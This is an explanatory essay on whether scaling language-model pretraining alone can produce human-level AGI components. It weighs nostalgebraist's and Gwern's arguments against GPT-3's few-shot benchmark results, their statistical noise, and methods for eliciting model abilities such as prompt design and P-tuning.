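# Can Scaling Language Models Alone Produce Human-Level Components of AGI?

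## The question, its terms and the two opposing arguments

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For several years, the most reliable way to improve one was to make it bigger. Between 2017 and early 2020, the largest models of the dominant design grew from 213 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to 17 billion. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, although it had been trained only to predict text, most of it from the internet.

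Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. GPT-3 raised the question of whether scaling up language models could produce such a system, or at least a working part of one. The machine-learning writer nostalgebraist concluded from the GPT-3 results that size alone would not be enough. The essayist Gwern took the same results as the best evidence yet that it might be.

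### Language models, prompts and fine-tuning

Most language models, including GPT-3, are transformers. A transformer is a fixed stack of layers in which each position in a text draws on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. The fixed depth limits how much the network can compute before it must produce its next word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network predicts each next piece of a very large body of text, and the weights are adjusted slightly to make the correct piece more probable. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

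Loss measures how bad the guesses are. For a single character it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the character that actually came next, and the loss on a whole text is the average. A model that gives the right character a probability of one half scores 1 bit there. A model that spreads its bets evenly over 256 possible characters scores 8. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern describes roughly what a model has picked up at each level on the way down:

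| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet; every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| A little under 3 | Which words tend to turn up near each other |
| About 2 | Sentences that start to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
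| About 0.7 | Level of a person doing the same guessing |

Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. The lowest possible loss is the Shannon entropy of text, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where the sum is over all possible texts and p(x) is the true probability of each.

The two standard ways to apply a pretrained model to a task are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. Suppose someone wants to translate French into English. With few-shot prompting, she types a short list of examples into the model's input, such as "chien: dog, maison: house, fromage:", and the model most likely continues with "cheese". The model's weights don't change, so the next user has to supply examples again. With fine-tuning, she collects hundreds or thousands of French sentences with their English translations. The model is given the French sentences, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights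 where its output differs from the translations. Afterwards, the model can translate a French sentence without any examples in the prompt.

Even a hundred word pairs would not teach anyone French, so it is not obvious how the examples in a translation prompt help a language model. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a long unfinished draft signed "nost", nostalgebraist recounts translation experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often produced an empty line or more French instead of attempting a translation. From these results, nostalgebraist thinks GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples helped by showing that a translation was wanted.

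A few-shot score therefore depends both on guessing which task the prompt writer has in mind and on doing that task. A model that could do the task but misreads the prompt gets too low a score. Larger models are better at both guessing and doing the task, so the rise in scores with model size can exaggerate how much skill at the task itself has grown.

Fine-tuning removes most of the guesswork, because the training signal shows exactly which output is wanted. nostalgebraist compares it to putting food at the end of a maze, which gives a mouse every reason to display what it knows. Fine-tuning might also teach the model something new instead of revealing what was there, but he doubted that this mattered much, since researchers had obtained the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, a small subset of the weights. That looks more like strengthening patterns the network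 already recognizes. Prompting and fine-tuning are both forms of querying, which is any method a person or another program uses to get a model to apply an ability to a given task.

### What "scaling alone" can mean

The phrase has stretched since 2020, and people who disagree about whether scaling is enough are often counting different things as scaling.

Scaling originally meant adding parameters, data and computing power to pretraining while keeping the method the same. nostalgebraist (2020) called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" for this reason. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now speaks of this kind of scaling in the past tense. He said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that pretraining was one particular recipe and "was the thing to scale". Gary Marcus, perhaps the best-known critic of the approach, likewise says in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*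 that an earlier paper of his targeted "pure pretraining scaling".

A wider sense of scaling includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a program, model or person) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, counts this as scaling. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), he traces his view to a document he wrote in 2017, which held that clever methods matter little compared with computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement as training scales up. Next-token prediction is one such objective and reaching a goal is another. He reports the same regular gains from reinforcement learning as from pretraining, on a wide variety of tasks. Sutskever says of this training, "I wouldn't even call it scaling",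 because he is more interested in whether it is the most productive use of the computers.

The definition of "scaling" affects how much progress can be credited to it. According to SemiAnalysis' industry report *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. If that account is right, someone who uses "scaling" to mean only pretraining has to say that it contributed almost nothing to those 18 months of progress, while Amodei can credit all of that progress to scaling.

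The widest sense covers whole systems, which include a model, its tools, its stored notes, and perhaps thousands of copies of the model. Marcus argues that these systems no longer count as scaling. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he says that Anthropic quietly added symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and procedures, to a neural network in its programming agent, Claude Code. The gains from scaling whole systems are also in doubt. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), is sceptical that running large numbers of agents in parallel will dramatically increase capability.

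From here on, "scaling alone" has its original meaning of larger pretraining and nothing else, because that is what nostalgebraist doubted. The wider meanings already include the sort of remedy he proposed, since reinforcement learning is fine-tuning directed by a grader, and the software around an agent queries a model from outside. Showing that pretraining, reinforcement learning and tools together reach human level would therefore not refute him, and may well confirm his view.

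### A whole AGI, or a part of one

A second distinction in the dispute is between expecting a language model to become an AGI and expecting an AGI to contain a language model.

Leo Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, took the second position a few months after GPT-3 appeared. He wrote that GPT-3 was clearly not an AGI, since it had no memory of past interactions and could not pursue goals. But he argued that because text describes the whole world, a good enough predictor of text must contain a model of the world, which other software can use. In his sketch, a search program prompts the language model for the actions available in a situation and the probable results of each, explores many such sequences, and picks the action with the best expected result. The program supplies the goal and does the planning, using the language model as its source of knowledge. Gao called this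 a thought experiment because GPT-3 was not yet good enough at predicting events. He identified the assumption that larger models would be much better at this as the one most likely to be wrong.

The component claim is the weaker of the two, and a much broader range of people find it plausible. Gwern expected large pretrained models to be "vital components" of later systems. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* expresses doubt that transformers can find theories that reach beyond their training data, but says something like GPT could be one component of a dangerous AI, roughly as the visual cortex is one component of a brain. Despite his disappointment, nostalgebraist thought that language models "might end up as sub-systems in an AGI one day".

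Here, an AGI component is a part that other parts of an AGI can rely on for human-level performance over a wide range of tasks. High scores on some tasks are not enough, nor are high scores that depend on a skilled person writing the prompt. In an artificial system, whatever operates the language model may know nothing about language, because the model is there to supply that knowledge. nostalgebraist asked how much worse than a human such an operator would be at finding prompts that work, and in 2021 he thought nobody knew.

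A component that other parts of a system rely on must do more than perform well on average. Gwern reported that he kept about one GPT-3 text in five, against one poem in 50 to 100 from GPT-2. One in five is enough for a person with taste, who can pick out the good text, but a program needs some way to identify it. Failures are also harder to work around when they are unpredictable. A student who gets half the questions on a mathematics test right has usually learned half the material, and a teacher can plan around the other half. nostalgebraist complained that a language model with the same score might be able to do every problem and still miss half of them, depending on phrasing or on nothing anyone could identify. Designers cannot plan the rest of a system around such failures. Errors also compound. If a job needs ten consecutive steps and each succeeds independently nine times in ten,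 the whole job succeeds about 35 percent of the time.

### The argument that scaling alone falls short

The argument itself is short. It appears in the comments under nostalgebraist's May 2020 post, where a reader who signed as dxu had pressed him on what few-shot prompting might become with still larger models. He went through the possible answers. As a tool for people, he expected fine-tuning always to win. As proof of general reasoning, he found the results too uneven. As an AGI component, he answered no, and gave his reason in one sentence. With its unstated premises written out, it goes as follows:

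1. On most tasks, few-shot results show no clear trend toward human level as models grow.
2. A component is worth only as much to the rest of a system as the rest can get out of it through the interface it offers. (Unstated.)
3. The interface that scaling alone provides is the prompt. (Unstated.)
4. So a transformer that is merely larger will not do as an AGI component.
5. So either something must query transformers more effectively, for example "fine-tuning controlled by another module", or the component will have to be a model of some other kind.

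The first premise is partly an observation and partly a forecast. nostalgebraist granted that average few-shot performance rose slowly with size, but held that on many individual tasks the curve had gone flat or was too noisy to read. dxu replied that a flat curve fits two hypotheses equally well: the design may be unsuited to the task, or the model may still be too small and performance may jump later. nostalgebraist's argument as stated does not rule out such a jump. The term "human level" is also somewhat imprecise, because the gap nostalgebraist pointed to on the flat tasks was with fine-tuned models, not people.

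The second premise is hard to reject outright. A system might bypass the prompt and read the network's internal activity directly, and nostalgebraist wondered whether that activity contained the right information even when a bad prompt kept it out of the output. But reading the activity directly would be a new way of querying the network, so this possibility supports his conclusion.

The third premise is the more vulnerable one. Pretraining produces weights, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. One could fairly argue that scaling provides a model that is easier to fine-tune, and that few-shot scores measure the wrong thing. nostalgebraist was half inclined to argue this himself. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he had assumed "obviously" nobody would adopt few-shot prompting as a practical technique, and that he was blindsided when OpenAI released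 GPT-3 as a service that customers use by writing prompts. The premise fits OpenAI's plan better than it fits his own expectations.

Even so, he thought that a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters already had a real, if noisy, grasp of most of what language tests measure, and that fine-tuning was a remarkably effective way to draw it out. He later noted that fine-tuned models several hundred times smaller than GPT-3 did about as well as GPT-3 did when prompted. Of the two options in the conclusion, his other beliefs therefore favour better querying, with a different kind of network as the alternative if querying fails.

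### The argument that scale is enough

The fairest short statement of the opposing case also comes from nostalgebraist, who set it out in 2021 so that he could say where he left it. He credits Gwern, among others, with making roughly the same argument. It has four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling if developers add computing power and data, with no new ideas needed. Since it is possible, someone will do it.
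2. Loss could fall very far, perhaps all the way to the entropy of text.
3. Predicting text perfectly requires most human abilities.
4. Ability rises fast enough, as loss falls, to matter in practice.

The first step rests on an unusually regular relation between computation and loss. In the formula that Gwern takes from the GPT-3 paper, loss is about 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the computation spent on training, in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts loss by about a tenth. (This loss is measured per token, which is a word or fragment of a word, so it can't be compared with the bits per character above.) GPT-3 used about 3,640 units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would give 1.24.

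The second step is openly a conjecture. Loss might stop falling earlier, when the remaining patterns are too hard for the network to learn, and nostalgebraist saw little evidence either way.

For the third step he offers examples. A perfect predictor of text could continue a textbook on an obscure branch of geometry, or both sides of a debate between leading economists, including the arguments each would invent on the spot. Gwern reaches the same conclusion by considering how much each skill lowers a model's loss. Readers notice at once when a model picks "he" or "she" at random after the name Janelle, but perfect command of such pronouns would lower average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive and who is dead in a story would lower it by far less. By the time a model writes fluently, it has already made nearly all the reductions in loss available from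 better spelling and grammar. It then falls short of a human guesser mostly in its grasp of logic, causality, common sense and other people's intentions, so further gains have to come from improving there.

Gwern's scaling hypothesis is broader than these four steps. The strong form is that once researchers have a design they can apply uniformly and enlarge, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge simply because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. In his example, a network learning arithmetic at first does best by memorizing sums. But a large body of text contains far too many sums to memorize, and at some point a general procedure for addition takes up less room than a list of answers. He contrasts this with a weak form, which he ascribes to the laboratory DeepMind, in which researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of a mind, and scale helps once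 they have it.

Even the strong form is compatible with other kinds of training. Gwern imagined a far larger transformer as the backbone of an agent that learns by reinforcement and plans across thousands of tasks. He and nostalgebraist therefore disagree less than the labels suggest. Both could accept a large pretrained model with something else attached, but they differ over how much pretraining contributes.

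### The step that nostalgebraist rejects

nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. The formula above converts computation into loss. It contains no rate for converting loss into ability. If one more tenfold increase makes a model noticeably smarter, the case for scale is urgent. If it takes a hundred of them, the first three steps can all be true and nobody will ever see the result. The abilities that people care about might also sit in the last sliver of loss above the entropy of text, a difference too small to measure.

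Gwern had shared this worry. He writes that the argument from prediction to intelligence had felt "too much like a magic trick", because it might have needed more text than exists or networks far larger than anyone could build. GPT-3 changed his mind because abilities had appeared at a price someone was willing to pay. The fourth step is therefore an inference from one or two observed jumps. In 2020 he wrote "I don't know" about what the next large fall in loss would bring.

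Nostalgebraist interpreted the same jumps as mostly noise reduction. He argued that the loss function penalizes a model most where it performs worst, so extra capacity goes first to its weakest areas. In his view, a small model becomes passable at almost everything, and a larger one is then wrong slightly less often at almost everything, without suddenly coming to understand. He predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", would remain weaker at abstract reasoning than in their other abilities, and would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not.

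He was already backing away from parts of this when he published it. A note he added in November 2021 mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities appeared quite suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Six months later Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that his hypothesis "holds up". Nostalgebraist's prediction about reasoning now looks wrong. By early 2026 Amodei could describe models progressing from the level of a smart high-school student to doctoral and professional work. But those models were trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as larger pretraining. Their success shows that nostalgebraist underestimated what transformers would be able to do, but leaves open whether scaling alone was responsible.

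The fourth step and the first premise of his 2020 argument may both be true, although they nearly contradict each other. One concerns what a model could do, and the other concerns what a prompt gets it to do. Ability might rise quickly with scale while prompts fail to elicit it, in which case the missing piece is a better way of querying the model.

### Three places to intervene

Any better way of querying a language model needs a controller, the part of a system that decides what to ask the model, what to train it on, or what to let it do next. Controllers differ mainly in what they change and when.

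A controller can steer a model's training by choosing the tasks. A grader scores the model's attempts, and fine-tuning changes its weights before it is deployed. This is the most straightforward reading of nostalgebraist's phrase about fine-tuning and another module, although he did not say what the module would be or where its standards would come from.

It can also leave the weights unchanged and work from outside the model, as the search program does in Gao's sketch. The results then depend on the choice of inputs and on which outputs the system keeps, which it sends back for another attempt, and what it stores for later.

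Or it can change the weights while the system is in use, so that doing one task makes the model better at later ones. nostalgebraist's phrase would cover this too, if the module kept fine-tuning after release. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel considers learning on the job decisive. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he observes that laboratories are paying to train skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet into models one at a time, and argues that this makes little sense if models will soon learn such skills on their own. Amodei told him two months later that training on many such tasks is meant to produce models that generalize beyond them, and that a model that can take in a million tokens already learns and adapts very well within that input, without changing its weights.

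## What GPT-3's few-shot results showed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 and plotted its scores on several dozen tests beside those of seven smaller models. nostalgebraist's first premise, that few-shot results on most tasks show no clear trend toward human level, is his reading of those plots. The underlying numbers only partly support it. They also don't establish why some curves were flat, and how widely his argument applies depends on the reason.

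### Eight models, three kinds of prompt

Brown and colleagues trained eight transformers of the same design on 300 billion tokens of text each. The smallest had 125 million parameters, and the next six roughly doubled in size each time, up to 13 billion. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion, more than 13 times as many as the model below it. Because of that gap, a score that rose by the same amount with every doubling of size would rise more than three times as much in the final step as in earlier ones, which could look like a sudden jump on a chart.

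The researchers tested every model with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained no solved examples, a one-shot prompt contained one, and a few-shot prompt contained as many as would fit into the model's input of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. The researchers mostly drew these examples at random from each test's training questions. On multiple-choice questions, they took the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer. They did not update the model's weights for any of the tests. They left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later work, so the paper compares a prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned versions of other models.

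### The scores

SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tasks. The natural baseline for GPT-3 is BERT-Large, an earlier transformer about 500 times smaller. BERT-Large was fine-tuned on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, while GPT-3 got 32 examples per task in its prompt. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | What it asks | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
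|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
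| WSC | Which noun a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | Questions about a passage with several right answers | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a news text | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| Average over all SuperGLUE measures | | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks and came close to the best system on COPA and ReCoRD. On WiC it did no better than chance.

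GPT-3 also struggled with ANLI, which asks whether one text follows from another. Its three rounds consist of questions that people chose because they fooled language models. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33 percent. GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 percent on the three rounds, compared with 73.8, 50.7 and 48.3 percent for the best fine-tuned systems. The smaller models all scored about the same as guessing.

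GPT-3 did much better on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. It scored 82.8 percent, above the previous record of 79.4, set by a fine-tuned model, though people still scored more than 10 points higher. Some of the test's material was in GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues flagged 29 percent of the questions as possibly contaminated, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the others. They suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier, because a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, but could not prove it.

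GPT-3's accuracy in arithmetic depended heavily on the number of digits. With 50 solved examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition and 98.9 percent of two-digit subtractions right. With three digits, it got 80.2 percent of additions and 94.2 percent of subtractions right. Its accuracy fell to about 25 percent at four digits and just under 10 percent at five. Memory explains very little of these results, since the researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating.

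### Flat, noisy and encouraging curves

The rising average, nostalgebraist objected, hid enormous differences between tasks, so he sorted the individual curves into three groups.

He said performance on some tasks had mostly flattened by 175 billion parameters, and the gap to fine-tuned models seemed unlikely to close. His examples were WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD, PIQA, OpenBookQA (a science quiz), ANLI, and at least five of the six reading-comprehension tests. He considered the results on BoolQ, CB and WSC too noisy to show whether the benefit of scale was large or close to zero. He found the trend more encouraging on COPA, ARC (school science exams), Winogrande (a harder pronoun test), much of the translation, tests of filling in a missing word or ending, and artificial tasks such as arithmetic.

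This sorting can be checked against the few-shot scores of the two largest models. QuAC, in which the model answers a student's questions about a text, represents the reading-comprehension tests here.

| Test | nostalgebraist's group | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | Flat | 40.9 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| MultiRC | Flat | 25.0 | 32.5 | 62.3 |
| OpenBookQA | Flat | 60.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
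| ReCoRD | Flat | 88.9 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| PIQA | Flat | 79.9 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| COPA | Encouraging | 86.0 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| ARC, harder half | Encouraging | 44.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| Winogrande | Encouraging | 70.0 | 77.7 | 84.6 |

QuAC fits his description well. Making the model 13 times larger raised its score by about 3 points, which left it 30 points below the best fine-tuned system. ReCoRD scores are also flat, but they are near the maximum, so this isn't a bad sign for a component. The PIQA benchmark doesn't belong in the group as he defined it, because GPT-3 had already passed the fine-tuned systems. But gains on PIQA had slowed, from more than 2 points per doubling of model size up to 13 billion parameters to about 0.6 points per doubling after that.

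MultiRC gained as much over the last increase in model size as Winogrande and slightly more than ARC, both of which he found encouraging. If scores kept rising by the same amount each time model size was multiplied by the same factor, MultiRC and ARC would both need a model roughly 30,000 times larger than GPT-3 to match the best fine-tuned systems. So "no clear trend" is too strong for many of these tasks. It is fairer to say that most of them had a trend, but on several it was far too shallow to be of practical use. That is still discouraging for anyone who hoped to reach human level by enlarging the model and prompting it.

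### Does the method have a ceiling?

The flat curves might mean that something about GPT-3 itself kept it from doing these tasks well. Brown and colleagues noticed that WiC, ANLI, RTE and CB, where GPT-3 was weak, all require comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that GPT-3 struggles with this because it reads from left to right, and each position draws only on earlier ones. When it processes the first sentence of a WiC question, it has no information about the second, or about which word it will have to compare. They conjectured that a model as large as GPT-3 that draws on text in both directions, as BERT does, would do better than GPT-3 when fine-tuned.

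"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also raises a broader concern. Pretraining gives every token equal weight regardless of its importance, and a useful assistant needs to act toward goals as well as predict. The paper says that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that another approach will probably have to supplement it. The candidates it lists include learning the objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the paper. Its limitations section comes very close to the conclusion about AGI components that nostalgebraist reached while criticizing the paper.

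"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" mentions physical common sense as an apparent limit of GPT-3. In informal trials, the model had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. nostalgebraist cited this as a deficit that persisted at every size. The evidence is thin, because the trials were informal and GPT-3 did well on PIQA, a benchmark of physical common sense.

Apart from such physical and spatial matters, he did not think transformers were incapable of these tasks, but he doubted that few-shot prompting was a good way to draw out what they know. In his exchange with dxu, he compared himself to a dog owner who is unimpressed by a study of whether dogs feel empathy, and then finds people treating him as a sceptic about dogs.

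### Sudden jumps and small tests

dxu's explanation for the flat curves was that the models might still have been too small. On eight tests, dxu argued, a flat or noisy stretch had already ended in a sudden rise. Seven of them appear below, with few-shot scores in whole percentages by model size in billions of parameters.

| Test | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 13 | 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
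| BoolQ | 43 | 61 | 62 | 64 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 78 |
| CB | 43 | 59 | 54 | 70 | 68 | 61 | 66 | 82 |
| RTE | 52 | 48 | 47 | 51 | 56 | 50 | 61 | 73 |
| WSC | 59 | 61 | 55 | 49 | 63 | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 35 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| Two-digit addition | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 56 | 100 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 27 | 67 |

The eighth was SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test on which dxu saw a jump at 1.3 billion parameters.

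nostalgebraist wrote that the point had struck him at first as fair and important. Then he looked at the graphs again and decided that the jumps were noise, the sort of bouncing around one expects when each plotted point rests on too little data. The SQuAD curve, he thought, looked like the other reading-comprehension curves with more noise added. He saw little use in arguing further about how to read the graphs.

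How much a score can vary by chance depends mainly on the number of questions. Every score in the CB row is a multiple of 1/56 before rounding, so the test almost certainly had 56 questions. The 13-billion-parameter model got 37 of them right, or 66.1 percent. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.661 × 0.339 / 56), or about 6.3 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 54 to 78 percent. GPT-3 got 46 right, or 82.1 percent, with an interval from about 72 to 92 percent.

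The jump between them is 16 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of √(6.3² + 5.1²), or about 8.1 points, and an interval of roughly 0 to 32 points for the true improvement. Nostalgebraist had said almost exactly this about such curves. In the same row, the score falls from 70 percent for the model with 1.3 billion parameters to 61 percent for the one with 6.7 billion. That is a difference of five questions, too few to conclude that a fivefold increase in size did harm. On SuperGLUE's separate test questions, GPT-3 scored 75.6 percent on CB, more than 6 points below its score here. Measuring the 13-billion model's score to within 2 points either way would have taken over 2,000 questions.

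WSC has the same problem. Its scores are all multiples of 1/104, and the researchers used the same set of examples in every WSC prompt, so a lucky or unlucky choice of examples would have shifted the whole score. Beyond 2.7 billion parameters, the RTE score fell before it rose, and the WSC score stopped rising at 13 billion, so the results don't support dxu's description of the gains on both tests as very regular.

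But noise cannot explain the whole list. Each arithmetic score comes from 2,000 problems and each symbol-removal score from 10,000 words, so luck accounts for a couple of points at most. Round 3 of ANLI used 1,500 questions, and Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of a score at 1.2 points. GPT-3's lead of 5.7 points over the next model is more than three times the standard error of the difference. On this test, which nostalgebraist had counted among the flat ones, dxu was right, because the seven smaller models all scored at the level of guessing and GPT-3 scored above it.

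He came to accept arithmetic as one such case. In the 2021 draft signed nost, he called it the only example he knew of in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly with scale. janus, replying to the draft, suggested why many tasks should behave this way. Suppose an answer takes 100 tokens and a single bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per token, it succeeds in more than a third of them. Smooth improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score on the whole task. nostalgebraist thought this might account for arithmetic, if a network has to work through several steps internally before it gives an answer.

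A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that the next model will also fail, and no evidence that it will succeed. All eight models almost always failed to reverse the letters of a word, with GPT-3 succeeding 0.44 percent of the time. dxu complained that nostalgebraist had made no firm predictions before the paper appeared. Nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected existing trends to continue and fine-tuning to stay well ahead. dxu replied that this hardly counted, because it left out where the curves would level off. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the theory of sudden jumps, which did not specify which tasks would jump or at what model size.

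### What a score at chance can hide

Both explanations assume that a few-shot score measures how well a model can do a task. By 2021, nostalgebraist objected mainly to that assumption.

He contrasted prompting with what he called ecological evaluation, which means testing a system in a situation where it has to use an ability to reach a goal or do what its training rewards. To test a language model this way, one can fine-tune it on the task, train a small additional layer that reads its internal activity, or build it into a reinforcement learning agent that does better if it uses what the language model has learned. A prompt offers no such incentive. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer would put next, and writers are often ignorant or careless. A good predictor therefore has to reproduce their mistakes, even when it has learned enough to avoid them.

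nostalgebraist's names for the two resulting errors are "guess-what-I-mean bias, type 1", when a capable model misreads the request and scores too low, and type 2, when a larger model's better guessing passes for more skill at the task.

A little algebra shows what the type 1 error does to a test with two possible answers. Let g be the share of questions on which the model grasps what the prompt is asking, and a its accuracy on those. On the rest it guesses. Its expected score is then

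g·a + (1 − g)·½ = ½ + g(a − ½).

GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and on which guessing yields 50 percent. This result is equally consistent with a model that cannot distinguish the meanings of a word and one that can do so perfectly but hasn't understood the request, since both would have to guess.

Other WiC scores suggest that the way the task was posed was the problem. With no examples in the prompt, the smaller models scored 0.00 percent. Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so something must have gone wrong in the format or the scoring. The task itself was also unclear. In one question, the expected answer was that "outfitter" was not used in the same way in a sentence about an outfitter who equipped a safari and a sentence about a man buying boots from a specialist outfitter.

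Brown and colleagues had tried several other wordings for WiC, and none worked well. But another commenter on nostalgebraist's 2020 post reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC by rewriting the prompt, with no fine-tuning. That would put GPT-3 at about 60 percent if the gap is to BERT-Large, or 63 percent if it is to the best system. WiC was the first example on nostalgebraist's list of flat curves, but much of its flatness seems to have come from the prompt.

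The paper's own results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, illustrate the type 2 error. When asked simply to continue the text, the smallest model scored 42.7 percent and GPT-3 scored 76.2. The researchers then rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with solved examples. GPT-3 rose to 86.4 percent, but the smallest model fell to 22.0, apparently because it could not follow the format. With the same passages and models, the gain from scale grew from 34 points to 64, so nearly half of the larger gain comes from the change of format.

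janus's experiments made a similar point about translation. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 19.9 on Romanian to English, on a scale called BLEU that measures how closely the output matches a reference translation. One example raised the score to 38.6, and 64 examples only to 39.5. janus suspected that such low first scores averaged good translations with the cases in which GPT-3 never tried to translate, and an experiment on French seemed to confirm this. According to nost, janus also found that once a prompt made the task clear, further examples no longer helped. One example could even do harm, because GPT-3 sometimes treated its content as relevant to the next sentence.

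The most striking of janus's results came from asking GPT-3 to sort five whole numbers. GPT-3 succeeded 28 percent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, and 50 percent of the time when the prompt included ten solved examples. It succeeded 76 percent of the time when janus gave no examples but wrote the request in the style of documentation for the programming language Python. The Python version contained no additional information about how to sort, so most of the difference came from how well the prompt elicited an ability GPT-3 already had.

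GPT-3 unscrambled words with rotated letters, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", in 3.7 percent of cases with no examples, 21.7 percent with one and 37.9 percent with 100. Such puzzles are probably rare in ordinary text, and the steady gain looks more like learning the task than recognizing it. Brown and colleagues concluded that few-shot prompting probably works differently on different tasks.

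### Letting training find the prompt

An obvious weakness of the WiC success as evidence about machines is that a person wrote the prompt. Someone who tries dozens of wordings, looks at the errors and tries again contributes a good deal of knowledge about language. nostalgebraist pointed out that the test then measures a human and a model working together. He added that people usually put much more effort into prompts for the largest model than for small ones, which biases the comparison.

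His preferred evidence was that a prompted GPT-3 had only matched BERT-Large. He reasoned that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, or its additional size had added almost nothing to its abilities. He wrote that nobody knew which was true, and that no amount of prompting could show it.

Four months later he added a correction to the draft: "'No one knows' here was wrong." He had since read the P-tuning paper, which appeared in March 2021. P-tuning replaces some of the words in a prompt with lists of numbers, the form the network uses internally for words. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives the right answers, so nobody needs to think of a wording. The resulting prompt may not correspond to any readable text. With this method, GPT-type models performed about as well on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size.

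That result undermines one explanation for a ceiling. If left-to-right reading had held GPT-3 back on tasks such as WiC, small GPT models should have stayed behind BERT however they were queried, but on SuperGLUE as a whole they did not. The result is weaker evidence about GPT-3 itself, because nostalgebraist knew of no similar test on a model of that size. Nor can any such test prove that a model lacks an ability. evhub, commenting on the draft, objected that training might also fail to reach something the model can do. nostalgebraist agreed that the method gives only a lower bound, but thought it a much better one, since a training algorithm that doesn't use a helpful ability is missing an easy improvement.

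P-tuning also partly answers his question of how a machine with no knowledge of language could operate a language model. The machine could let an algorithm search for the prompt, using the model's errors as a guide. The algorithm needs solved examples to learn from and access to the network's internal workings, so it cannot work through an ordinary text prompt. He had said transformers would need a more effective way of being queried, controlled from outside, and P-tuning is a modest version of that.

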